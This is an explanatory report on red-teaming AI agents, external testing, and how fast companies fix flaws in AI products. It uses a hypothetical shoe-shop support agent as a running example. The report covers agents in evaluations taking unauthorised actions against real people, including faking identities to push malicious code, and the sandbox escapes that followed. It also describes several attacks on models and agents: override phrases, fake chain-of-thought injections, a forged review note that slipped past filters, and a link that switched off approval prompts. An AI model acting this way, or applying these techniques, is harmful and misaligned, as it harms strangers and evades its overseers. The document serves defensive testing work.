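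The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one exercise, and in 10 of them agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. General security monitoring caught the activity after three days, and staff shut down every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm. It had judged open access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and hadn't revisited that decision soon enough.

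| Where | First known activity outside the test | When staff found or stopped it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sandboxes | 26 May | Stopped after an alert on 19 July | About 54 days |
| Irregular's environments, first three Anthropic incidents | April | Found on 24 July | About three months |
| Irregular's environments, fourth Anthropic incident | January | Found in August | About seven months |
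| AISI's exercise | 25 July | Found and stopped on 28 July | Three days |

### Testing the isolation

Before July, Anthropic had relied largely on correct set-up to contain its hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks its outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and with no internet connection. By default, the test environment's only outside connection should be to the model. Irregular has gone further and, according to Semafor, cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new containment process.

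The shop could do a small version of this before each staging check. A script would try to open an outside website, send an email to an outside mailbox that the shop controls, and pay a one-cent refund to a real card. If any attempt succeeded, the check wouldn't start. Test customers can have addresses at example.com, which nobody can register, so the shop won't repeat Irregular's naming mistake. A separate program should block and report any outgoing connection during the check, in case somebody changes a setting after it starts.

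The tasks also need to be possible, because an agent that can't finish a task as intended is more likely to look for another way. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test involved. OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. AISI now checks that each task has a proper solution, and Anthropic asks its testers to do the same. Anthropic also advises phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the agent has no access may be false.

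Somebody also has to read the logs soon after each run. For many of its tests, Anthropic had reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 10% sample of its 141,006 runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six that went wrong. For the shop, a program can compare every run with the list of permitted actions and alert a person with the authority to stop the check.

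This matters more as tests become more frequent. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a team doing 1,000 runs a quarter would have a 4% chance of at least one such incident that quarter, and a team doing 300 a night would have a 69% chance. These figures are only an illustration, because a support agent is much less likely than a hacking test to attack a stranger's website. They also assume that runs fail independently, but one wrong setting can affect every run until someone corrects it. If the shop's staging agent is accidentally connected to the real mail server and sends 300 test emails a night, 2,100 emails could go out before a weekly log check, whereas an automatic stop could limit that to one.

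## What do human and external red teams find that automated tests miss?

Skilled people find flaws that nobody has written a test for, especially attacks combining weaknesses that look harmless separately. Automated attackers are now very good at the narrower job of finding words that work once somebody has chosen the target and the place to plant the attack. Outside teams have found serious flaws in well-tested products, but there is little evidence on how much more they find than insiders would with the same time and access.

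### An engagement at the shoe shop

Suppose the shop hires two outside testers to attack its support agent for two weeks in September. The work has six stages:

1. Scope: the shop and the testers agree in writing which systems the testers may attack, what they should try to achieve and whom to call if something goes wrong. The courier's systems and real customers' accounts are off limits.
2. Access: the shop decides what to give the testers. With only the public email address, they learn how far a stranger could get. With the system prompt, the tools' code and the filters' scores, they spend less of the fortnight guessing.
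3. Attack period: the testers list the ways in, choose the most promising and try them. A success often opens another route, so they can't plan the whole fortnight in advance.
4. Report: for each finding, the testers write down how to repeat the attack, how often it works, what harm it allows and how severe they think it is.
5. Repair: a manager gives each severe finding an owner and a deadline, or signs a statement that the shop accepts the risk.
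6. Retest: the testers repeat each attack with variations, and the shop adds the original to its regression suite.

On the fourth day, one tester notices that anyone who quotes an order number can add a second email address for delivery updates. The other notices that the agent will send a refund, as a gift card, to any email address on the order. The developers knew about both features and thought they were harmless. But the shop prints the order number on return labels, so a stranger who has seen the label on a returned parcel can use the two features together to collect the customer's refund. The regression suite has a passing test for each feature but doesn't test the combination.

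If the testers saved this for a report at the end of the third week, the shop would lose 17 days, so the contract should require them to report severe findings the day they confirm them.

The shop also needs a rule for counting findings, because repeated findings can make a report look more substantial than it is. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of ordinary penetration testing, merged a tester's reports when they shared a target, a point of attack and a result. It also did not count extra data that a tester copied using access they had already reported.

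### What the date and the outsiders add

The shop's own engineers could have found the gift-card trick if they'd had two weeks free. They rarely get that much time, because even an afternoon set aside for attacking the agent is easy to give up when something urgent breaks. Once the shop has booked and paid for two weeks of the testers' time, nobody can quietly use it for other work.

But time alone might not have been enough. The engineers assume only the customer knows an order number, because it looks that way from inside the database. An outsider who has just received a parcel from the shop doesn't make that assumption. Testers lose this advantage as they get to know a product, which is a reason to change at least one member of the team from time to time.

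Outsiders also have less reason to play down a finding, since they don't have to ship the product. They aren't fully independent, because the shop pays them and they would like to be hired again. It helps if the report goes to someone who can delay a release and doesn't run the support agent.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red, the automated attacker from the vending-machine trial, is the strongest published challenge to the idea that good red-teaming needs people. OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which an attacker model and several defender models learn by competing.

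Each round starts with an ordinary task for a defender, such as answering a question from the user's files. OpenAI chooses one place where an outsider could plant text and gives the attacker a goal, such as stealing a password. The attacker drafts some text, tries it on the defender and revises it based on what the defender does. It submits a final version when it stops revising or runs out of time. Automated checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. The attacker earns a reward if the final version works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. Training then adjusts both models, so each faces a harder opponent in later rounds.

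In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of tricks, much as the tools in the PIPETTE study did. Adding defenders with different strengths encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses. The full training run used about as much computing power as the same stage of training for OpenAI's recent commercial models.

GPT-Red's attacks became more elaborate with training. Early ones told the defender to ignore its previous instructions. Later ones included text that imitated the defender's private reasoning, so the defender treated the attacker's plan as its own. According to OpenAI, these "fake chain-of-thought" attacks worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1.

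OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by rebuilding the scenarios from a public contest held in late 2025. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

### What the 84% and 13% compare

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios and fixed the user's task, the place for the attack and the harmful action in each.

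The contestants as a group beat GPT-5.1 in more scenarios than the 13% suggests. The organisers kept a collection of successful attacks, with at most nine per scenario for each model. It includes 109 attacks on GPT-5.1, so people must have beaten that model in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. The share is probably higher among the scenarios they tried on it, because GPT-5.1 was added to the contest late. The 13% is probably the success rate of a typical human-written attack, since OpenAI calls it an average. GPT-Red could practise on the target before it submitted anything. A company that hires a red team cares about everything the team finds, so the 32% is closer to the number it needs, though GPT-Red still looks better.

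Part of GPT-Red's lead comes from being able to test and revise its attacks. GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI built GPT-Red from, roughly matched the human figure when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and did much better once it could query the target and revise. On ten separate data-theft tasks where both models could do this, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the hard ones. GPT-Red's special training therefore also helps, mainly with difficult targets.

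The contestants had another handicap, because in most scenarios their attacks had to cause the harmful action without leaving any sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-Red had to meet the same condition. In the contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), people had to get the agent to finish the user's task as well as the attacker's, while the paper's automated attacks only had to achieve the attacker's goal.

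A larger limitation is that the organisers had already done much of a red team's work by deciding that a product review was a good place to hide instructions and that posting a false one-star rating was a harm worth testing. Given that starting point, GPT-Red would probably find a working attack on the shoe shop's agent faster than a person. The gift-card trick is different because nobody had identified the label on a parcel as a place to start. OpenAI warns in a footnote that the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better and that people may find scenarios or classes of attack it hasn't covered. It also says that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks.

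People used to have their clearest lead over automated attackers in multi-turn conversations. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) found that multi-turn human attacks succeeded 19 to 65 percentage points more often than a combination of automated attacks, depending on the defence. Automated attackers have improved a great deal since then, so those figures are out of date. But GPT-Red's contest result doesn't show that the gap has closed, because the contest allowed only one planted message per attempt.

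The contest also shows how much red-team results depend on which people a company hires. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One person supplied all 63 attacks based on a fake control panel for a simulated world, and that idea worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A red team without that person might have needed much longer to find it. A red-team firm's past reports and the names of the people it will send are therefore more informative than the number of testers.

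### When the attacker stops winning

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red's success rate in the rebuilt contest then fell below 4%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own message. Fake chain-of-thought attacks, which had nearly always worked on GPT-5.1, succeeded less than 10% of the time.

These are large improvements, but GPT-5.6 had trained against the same attacker that was testing it. OpenAI checked for this by holding back the strongest attacks and some categories of task from training. On these harder tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks, depending on the category. It also resisted every human attack in the contest collection, although the automatic grader wrongly scored one as a success. But people wrote those attacks in 2025 for older models, and a new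 contestant would try different ones.

When an automated attacker stops succeeding, the product may be safe, or the attacker may no longer be generating new kinds of attack. Running it more often can't show which is true. A team needs a different attacker, such as a skilled person. Human testers can be useful even if they succeed less often than GPT-Red, as long as they find attacks it misses.

The shoe shop can't use GPT-Red because OpenAI keeps it in-house. The shop can still benefit by renting a model that was trained against GPT-Red, and it can use an ordinary model as its own attacker. That attacker would be closer to GPT-5.5 in the ten-task comparison, which did well on the easy targets and then stalled.

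### What security teams report

Cobalt, which sells human-led penetration tests, surveyed about 450 security leaders and practitioners for its 2026 report, *The AI Pentesting Pulse*. Among respondents, 78% had experienced critical misses by purely automated scanning tools. Only 9% were open to fully autonomous testing, down 20 points in a year, and 47% preferred to use automation for less important systems and people for critical ones.

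Accounts of the survey differ on what the 9% means. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* describes it as the share of organisations that rely entirely on AI automation for testing, whereas Cobalt's own article describes a change in what companies would consider.

Cobalt has an interest in the result. According to TechIntelPro's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in Last Year*, an outside research firm, Emerald Research, ran the survey for Cobalt's annual report. This makes invented answers less likely, but the questions could still be slanted. A security team that had seen one bad miss among thousands of good results could truthfully be part of the 78%. There is also no comparable figure for human testers. A team usually learns that a scanner missed a flaw when a human tester finds it, and if both miss it, nobody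 reports it until an attacker finds it. A survey like this will therefore tend to make whichever test comes last look better.

The 78% figure is still believable for the tools that most companies own. Cobalt argues that scanners miss flaws in AI products because they send single queries, while many attacks need a conversation. That criticism is fair for simple scanners, but much less so for GPT-Red, which revises its attacks after seeing how the target responds. So the survey is decent evidence that security teams have lost confidence in the automated tools they bought, but poor evidence about the best automated attackers.

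Cobalt's test records are more useful for seeing what human-led engagements find. Prompt injection made up 37.6% of the findings in its AI tests. Another 10.2% came from "insecure output handling", in which a product passes the model's text to another program without checking it. In the shoe shop, this could happen if the agent copied a customer's message into an internal web page and the page ran code hidden in the message. A test that covered only the agent's replies would probably miss this.

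### People with and without AI

Yu and colleagues ran a better comparison, although their target was an ordinary computer network. They recruited 40 people, paired them by experience, and randomly chose one person in each pair to be allowed an AI coding agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of the network. They also had the AI agent attack it alone.

People working with AI made more valid findings and reached more machines than those without it, though the highest individual score went to someone working without AI. The agent on its own didn't gain control of any internal machine. This is weak evidence about the strongest models, since the researchers chose DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash partly because it would help with authorised testing without frequent safety refusals. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December 2026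 two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest simulated network that AISI had built.

Testers who used the same AI tended to follow similar attack paths, although some steered it in a new direction. Five testers with the same assistant may therefore try a narrower range of attacks than the shop expects. The shop could ask one tester to work without AI for the first few days, or give each tester a different model.

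The AI-assisted group also attacked far more systems outside the agreed scope. What the AI treated as a permitted target could change during a test, even with a person in charge. A written list of forbidden systems is no longer enough, so the shop should also block the testers' machines from reaching those systems, just as it isolates its staging environment.

### Two minor flaws in ChatGPT Agent

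The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, provided the clearest public example of a combined attack in 2025 when it targeted ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out computer tasks for users. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's team got early access, learned how the system worked, and then attacked the released version.

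The team found two previously unknown traditional software flaws. At first, both seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them, but the team got around those protections by adding a prompt injection that took over the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it would have let an attacker control the computers the agent could reach in that session and act as the user on websites where the user had logged in.

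An automated test could easily have missed this. A software scanner might have flagged the two flaws, but somebody would have rated them low, as CAISI's own experts first did. A prompt-injection tool might have hijacked the agent without showing that the hijack made those flaws exploitable. Finding the attack took a team with experts in both fields who kept working on two flaws that looked like dead ends. The team also used automation, with ChatGPT Agent itself helping to find the flaws.

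OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It doesn't say when they were discovered, but it released the product in July and published its account on 12 September, so they went undetected for at most a little over ten weeks. A badly timed quarterly engagement would have taken longer to find them. The case doesn't show that outsiders were necessary, because OpenAI doesn't say how much time its own staff had spent looking for attacks of this type.

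### Weekly testing with government teams

From May to August 2025, AISI attacked the OpenAI safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological misuse, including weapons. The work looked less like a scheduled engagement than a continuing exchange, with the two teams meeting roughly once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked the new version. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

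AISI's testers looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that work on a wide range of forbidden requests. They also tested the whole product and found settings that let harmful content in or out without triggering the moderation system. OpenAI responded by changing the product, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its filters. By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak that got past all of them now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

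AISI had help that a criminal wouldn't have. OpenAI gave it models without some of the usual refusals, let it read the written reasoning of the monitoring models, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This made the testing faster, but some of the flaws would have been much harder for an outsider to find. A company that gives its testers this much access should record whether each attack also works without it. Otherwise it may spend its repair time on flaws that few attackers could exploit.

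Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which government testers attacked successive versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that look for jailbreaks, before and after release. In one attack, the testers got content past the filter by adding a note that falsely claimed a person had already reviewed it, a flaw Anthropic could patch. Another attack encoded whole harmful conversations in a way the filters didn't recognise, and Anthropic decided to restructure its safeguards because a patch would have left the underlying weakness in place.

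The forged review note is the same kind of trick as the shoe shop's forged warehouse confirmation. Once someone has thought of such a trick, it makes an excellent automated test. The government teams also built a system that improved their attacks automatically, and it turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. The work of these human red teams was therefore already partly automated in 2025.

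### Does sustained testing find more?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that ongoing work with outsiders finds more than single evaluations. Anthropic attributes this to testers getting to know the system, which lets them find more complicated flaws. This is plausible, but both companies were describing their own programmes, in posts published on the same day to explain the value of the partnerships, and neither had a control group. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from AISI, confirms that AISI had detailed access to both companies' systems but adds no findings.

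The claim also combines two ideas. The first is that more testing finds more flaws, which is almost certainly true. In the prompt-injection contest, successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign that people were running out of attacks. The second is that a team finds more flaws in the same number of hours when it spreads those hours over months. Neither company's account separates the effect of spreading out the work from the effects of extra hours and unusually deep access.

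There are good reasons to think spreading the hours over several months helps. Testers can attack each repair while they still remember the original flaw, and they can return to an idea that didn't work in May when a new feature appears in July. But they also lose time picking up where they left off, and after a few months they may start to share the developers' assumptions. A fair trial would give two similar teams the same access and total hours, with one working for six weeks straight and the other for one week in each of six months. The developer would then compare the number and severity of the flaws they found, including flaws introduced after the first team had finished, since finding those is one of the main reasons to keep testing.

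Some of the benefit may come from telling the developer sooner. If testers report everything at the end of a quarter, findings take an average of about 45 days to reach the developer, compared with three or four days if they meet weekly. A one-off engagement with same-day reporting would also avoid that delay, so the shop can get this part of the benefit without paying for a year-round team.

### Outside testing in 2026

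Public evidence from 2026 is better on contests than on government tests of products. Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat their contest every quarter. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organiser, Gray Swan, held rounds in the first quarter and then in April, June, July and August, so the contest was nearly monthly by summer. Gray Swan has also started a three-week bounty for prompt injections against agents running with the software that surrounds them in real use. The bounty should be more informative for companies like the shoe shop than the 2025 contest, which asked suppliers to turn off their extra filters.

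AISI's newest result, on the simulated network, measures how well models can attack other people's systems, not how well a product resists attack. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had not released the document, so outsiders can't judge what those tests cover.

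Outside testing can also stop at short notice. AISI explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after its own agents acted against real people, and resumed most of its work only around the end of September. That month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until US authorities had tested them. Both companies had launched new models on 22 September, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

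A shoe shop's external testers can fall ill, go out of business or be busy when it needs them. If one quarterly engagement is cancelled, any flaw that only those testers would have found goes undetected for another 91 days. The shop should have a second firm it can call and, if neither firm is free, give its own engineers the fortnight to do the testing.

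## How quickly are severe findings in AI products fixed?

Companies leave most severe findings in AI products open for a long time. In Cobalt's 2026 figures, companies had fixed only 38% of the severe flaws its testers found in these products, and the median repair took 36 days. Suppliers have repaired some well-publicised flaws within a week, but those cases are not typical.

### Cobalt's figures for AI products

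Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 16,500 penetration tests over five years, at more than 2,700 organisations. Cobalt removed its clients' details and gave the records to an outside research firm, the Cyentia Institute, to analyse. Two of the figures for AI products changed a good deal in a year:

| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI findings that testers rated severe | 32% | 32% |
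| Share of all findings that testers rated severe | 13% | 12% |
| Share of severe AI findings that companies fixed | 21% | 38% |
| Typical time to fix them | 19 days | 36 days |

AI products had the lowest repair rate of any product type Cobalt tests. The rate for APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange data, was 77%.

The two repair times may not be the same kind of average. Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) calls the 19 days a mean, but the company called both figures medians in a later article. If the 19 was a mean, the real rise is probably larger, because a few slow repairs usually raise the mean above the median.

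The samples may also be small. Cobalt's article on the 2026 data doesn't give the number of AI findings, but the smallest possible total can be estimated from its percentages. Prompt injection made up 37.6% of findings, and testers rated 34.4% of those severe. Leaks of sensitive information made up 6.2%, with 28% severe, and the article has similar pairs for other types of flaw. The smallest total that fits all of them is 402 findings, which would mean about 130 severe ones and about 50 repairs. The same calculation for Cobalt's list of common AI findings from 2024 gives a minimum of 165, or about 53 severe findings and 11 repairs. Larger totals would fit too, and the 2025 report also covers other years. But if the true numbers are close to these minimums, the 19-day figure is based on one or two dozen repairs and could easily be off by a week.

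### How the median can rise while repairs improve

The median covers only the flaws that companies have fixed. Cobalt argues that in 2025 teams were fixing the easy ones, and that by 2026 they had moved on to flaws that need a new design, a supplier's help or a retrained model. An invented example shows how this would work. Suppose testers find ten severe flaws in the shoe shop's agent each year:

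| Flaw | Days to fix, last year | Days to fix, this year |
|---|---|---|
| A filter misses one phrase | 10 | 8 |
| The order tool accepts other customers' order numbers | 28 | 20 |
| The agent obeys instructions in product reviews | Still open | 52 |
| The agent believes forged documents | Still open | 120 |
| Six others | Still open | Still open |
| **Share fixed** | **20%** | **40%** |
| **Median time to fix** | **19 days** | **36 days** |

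The team has become faster at both easy repairs and has managed two hard ones, yet its median has nearly doubled.

Cobalt's explanation is plausible, but the same pattern can appear when a team hasn't improved. Suppose a team always fixes four flaws in ten, after 10, 28, 52 and 120 days. An analyst who checks 45 days after the test sees two repairs and a median repair time of 19 days, while one who checks after 150 days sees four repairs and a median of 40 days. Cobalt only began testing AI products in 2022, so companies may not have had long to fix many of the flaws in the 2025 figures.

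The published data contain little evidence that early repairs have sped up. In the 2026 data, companies fixed 38% of severe AI findings, half of them within 36 days, so they had fixed about 19% of all severe AI findings by day 36. In the 2025 data, they had fixed about 10% by day 19 and 21% in total, so the share fixed by day 36 was between 10% and 21%. SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025) reports that the AI repairs in that data usually took between a week and a month, which would put the share closer to 21%. The rise from 21% to 38% could therefore come entirely from repairs that took longer than a month.

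Cobalt could settle this by publishing the share of each year's findings that companies fixed within 30 and 90 days, leaving out any that are too recent to judge.

### The fastest and slowest organisations

Across all products, not only AI, organisations differ widely in how quickly they fix severe findings. The half-life of these findings was 10 days for the fastest tenth of organisations and 249 days for the slowest tenth. (Half-life, unlike the median above, accounts for flaws that are still open.) Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), the analysts' own summary, adds that both groups start with about the same share of severe findings, so the difference arises after they receive the test report.

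Some of the gap comes from the ranking itself. A company with only three severe findings can land in the top tenth because it had one good week, or in the bottom tenth because one flaw was hard to fix. Ranking organisations on one year's findings and then comparing their half-lives the next year would show how much of the gap lasts. The gap would probably still be large, but 25-fold is likely an overestimate.

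Executives also give a much more favourable account of repairs than the people who do them. In Cobalt's survey, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently meets its repair deadlines, compared with 15% of practitioners. The two groups probably work mostly for different companies, so the gap doesn't show that executives and staff disagree about the same team. Still, the test records are more consistent with the practitioners' answers. According to Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026), the median organisation takes 39 days to resolve severe findings, while companies often set a deadline of seven days.

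The way companies report repairs may explain part of the disagreement. The shoe shop's closed findings took a median of 19 days to fix last year, and an executive who saw only that figure would think the shop had done well. The engineers would also know about the eight flaws that were still open.

### Does continuous testing make repairs 4.5 times as likely to be quick?

Cobalt reports that 45% of organisations with a "programmatic" approach, in which testing is continuous and tied into development, fix critical findings within three days, compared with 10% of other organisations. Both figures are self-reported in the survey.

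Cobalt's *How to Get Top-Right of the Offensive Security Leaders Quadrant* (2026) explains that the company grouped organisations by both their testing strategy and how well they met repair deadlines. The 45% figure covers only organisations that scored well on both. Cobalt put those with a programmatic strategy but slower repairs in a separate group. Part of the result therefore comes from how the groups were chosen.

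If the slower programmatic group is the same size as the faster one and meets the three-day target 10% of the time, the rate for all programmatic organisations would be 27.5%. The comparison also leaves out organisations that test ad hoc, which meet the target 6% of the time. Averaging them equally with the compliance-driven organisations gives 8%, so the ratio would be about 3.4.

In the leading group, 51% of organisations had set a three-day deadline for critical findings, compared with 15% of the compliance-driven group. If no organisation without that deadline fixed its critical findings within three days, then 88% of the leading organisations with the deadline met it, compared with 67% of the compliance-driven ones, a ratio of 1.3. Most of the 4.5 ratio between the groups would then come from more of the leading group having set the deadline. A tight deadline may well speed up repairs,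 but companies may also set one only when they already know they can meet it.

The survey results also depend on who responded. Executives were almost four times as likely as practitioners to say that their organisation meets its deadlines, so a group with more executives would appear to fix findings faster.

Funding could explain some of the difference, because money pays for both frequent testing and more engineers. Cobalt rejects this because some rich companies fix findings slowly and some lean teams fix them quickly, but budgets could still affect the average despite those exceptions. Company size might also matter. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees took a median of 61 days to resolve severe findings, compared with 27 days for those with 100 or fewer.

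Frequent and annual tests may also find different flaws. A team that tests each release finds many flaws in recent code that the programmer still remembers. An annual test is more likely to find flaws built into the product years ago. Recent flaws are easier to fix, which is a benefit of frequent testing, but that doesn't mean the same old flaw would get fixed sooner.

Financial companies don't fit the claim well. In Cobalt's *State of Pentesting in Financial Services and Insurance Industries* (2026), 62% of them test programmatically, compared with 53% of organisations overall, and they test their AI products more than any other sector. Yet their half-life for severe findings is 55 days, which is in the middle of the ten sectors and much longer than the software industry's 38. The survey included only 65 people from finance and insurance, and their rules may slow down every change, so this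 doesn't refute the claim either.

Cobalt sells continuous testing by subscription, so it has an interest in the 4.5 figure. Continuous testing probably helps some companies fix flaws faster, but the survey can't show by how much.

A randomised trial could test whether continuous testing leads to faster repairs. Researchers would recruit companies that test once a year, then switch a random half to continuous testing now and the rest a year later. Cobalt recommends combining continuous testing with tickets, and either could be responsible for faster repairs. Within each half, some companies would therefore receive findings as tickets in their developers' own system and others as a written report. Engineers who didn't know which group a company was in would rate how hard each flaw was to fix. The main result would be the share of severe findings fixed after three days and after thirty, counting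 open findings in the total and retesting to confirm each repair.

If the true rates were 45% and 10%, a trial with about 25 companies in each group would have a good chance of detecting the difference. If they were 20% and 10%, it would need about 200 in each. A cheaper option would be to use Cobalt's existing records to compare companies before and after they switched with others that hadn't switched yet. But a company may change its testing because it has hired a new security chief, who would have sped up repairs anyway.

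### Why AI flaws stay open

In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, attributes the low repair rate largely to flaws inside the models, which a customer's security staff often can't fix. He told SC Media in 2025 that the customer has to replace the whole model with an updated version and so depends entirely on the supplier. The shoe shop would have to wait for a new model and then test it from scratch, since it may be easier to attack in some other way.

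But many flaws in AI products have nothing to do with the model. The most common finding in Cobalt's AI tests in 2024, at 19.4% of the total, was SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a product and the database runs them. Stored cross-site scripting, another old web flaw, made up 9.7%. Developers have known how to fix both for many years and don't need a model supplier's help. Cobalt also blames a lack of expertise and the pressure to launch quickly for slow fixes, and says many companies in practice accept the risk of leaving flaws open.

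Prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection. A developer can fix SQL injection by changing the line of code that builds the database command, so that the database treats whatever a customer types purely as data. A language model has no such line to change, because it has to interpret a customer's email to answer it. The developer can reword the model's instructions or ask for a retrained model, but either change may only make the attack less likely to work. If the attack's success rate falls from 50% to 2%, someone has to decide whether the flaw is fixed, and engineers could reasonably disagree about that.

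Prompt injection rose from 11.5% of Cobalt's AI findings in 2024 to 37.6% in the 2026 data. If the two lists use the same categories, the typical AI finding has become harder to fix. That could also have lengthened the median repair time, and it would make the rise in the share of findings fixed more impressive.

Fixes can also block legitimate use. The shop could stop the forged-confirmation trick by rejecting every email that includes a forwarded message from the warehouse, but it would also turn away honest customers whose parcels the warehouse forgot to register. If the shop gets 2,000 emails a day and a new filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, it blocks 20 legitimate emails daily. The team therefore has to test the fix on ordinary emails as well as attacks, and may need several versions before the customer-service manager accepts one.

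### Cases with published dates

Repairs reported in the news are much faster. *AgentForger* was a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which companies use to automate work in email and other systems. An attacker could put instructions for the agent-building tool in a link to ChatGPT. If an employee clicked the link while logged in and had already connected an account such as email, the tool would build an agent that followed the attacker's instructions, with its approval prompts switched off.

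The security company Zenity reported the flaw to OpenAI on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it within four days, according to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026). SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* dates the fix to 8 June. OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the instructions, so it didn't have to make the model better at recognising an attack. Zenity disclosed the flaw publicly on 23 July.

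In an earlier case, another security company, Aurascape, found a way to run its own commands on the temporary computer that ChatGPT's Agent Mode uses, and reported it on 4 August 2025. OpenAI confirmed the problem the same day and patched it within two weeks. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI combined in its attack on ChatGPT Agent in one business day.

In all three cases, the weakness was at least partly in software that OpenAI controlled. Microsoft took 62 days to fix the Copilot Studio flaw, in which an agent followed a stranger's instructions. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference fits the reasons above.

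Quick fixes are also overrepresented in published cases. Security researchers usually wait for a repair before they describe a flaw, because publishing earlier would help attackers. Suppliers are also more willing to have the dates published when a fix took four days than when it took eight months. Cobalt's clients hadn't fixed 62% of their severe AI findings, and most of those will never appear in a press release. The published dates also leave out the time before the flaw was detected.

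### How fast attackers exploit ordinary software

Attackers often exploit flaws in ordinary software before a patch is available. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw was −7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the maker released a patch. The figure was 63 days in 2018 and −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

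Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed flaws with severity scores of 7 to 10 that attackers had exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. The median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to the US government's list of known exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. The first attacks may have come before the listing.

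Both sets of times cover only flaws that somebody exploited. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* puts the share of disclosed flaws that were exploited at 0.8% in 2025, so these times don't show that attackers will exploit a typical severe flaw within a week. Mandiant bases its report on its own investigations of targeted attacks, which rarely hit small shops.

The figures apply best to AI products that many companies share. Attackers have good reason to spend a lot of time on a flaw in ChatGPT or Copilot Studio because it works on thousands of customers. The same is true of a jailbreak for a popular model, which might work on the shop's agent even if the person who devised it has never heard of the shop.

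They carry over less well to a flaw that exists only in the shop's own agent. With ordinary software, attackers can learn about a flaw from the published patch and use it against customers who haven't installed the patch. The shop's customers have nothing to install, so they don't face this risk once the shop has fixed its agent.

AI tools may also find some kinds of flaw faster than others. In *Demystifying AI Exploits*, Czarniak (2026) explains that automated agents do best when success is obvious, such as when a program crashes, and worse with flaws that depend on a company's unwritten business rules. The refund trick depends on such a rule, but a thief doesn't need to understand the rule to try the trick and see whether the money arrives.

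## Which kinds of fix close a severe flaw fastest?

Switching off the affected feature closes a severe flaw fastest, often within hours, but honest customers lose the feature too. Repairs that let them keep it can take weeks. For most severe flaws, a team should therefore contain the problem first and work on a lasting repair while the containment is in place.

### The available fixes

The times in this table are rough estimates for a company that has prepared for each kind of fix:

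| Fix | Time to go live | What it stops | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the feature or model | Minutes to hours | Every attack that uses it | Honest customers lose it |
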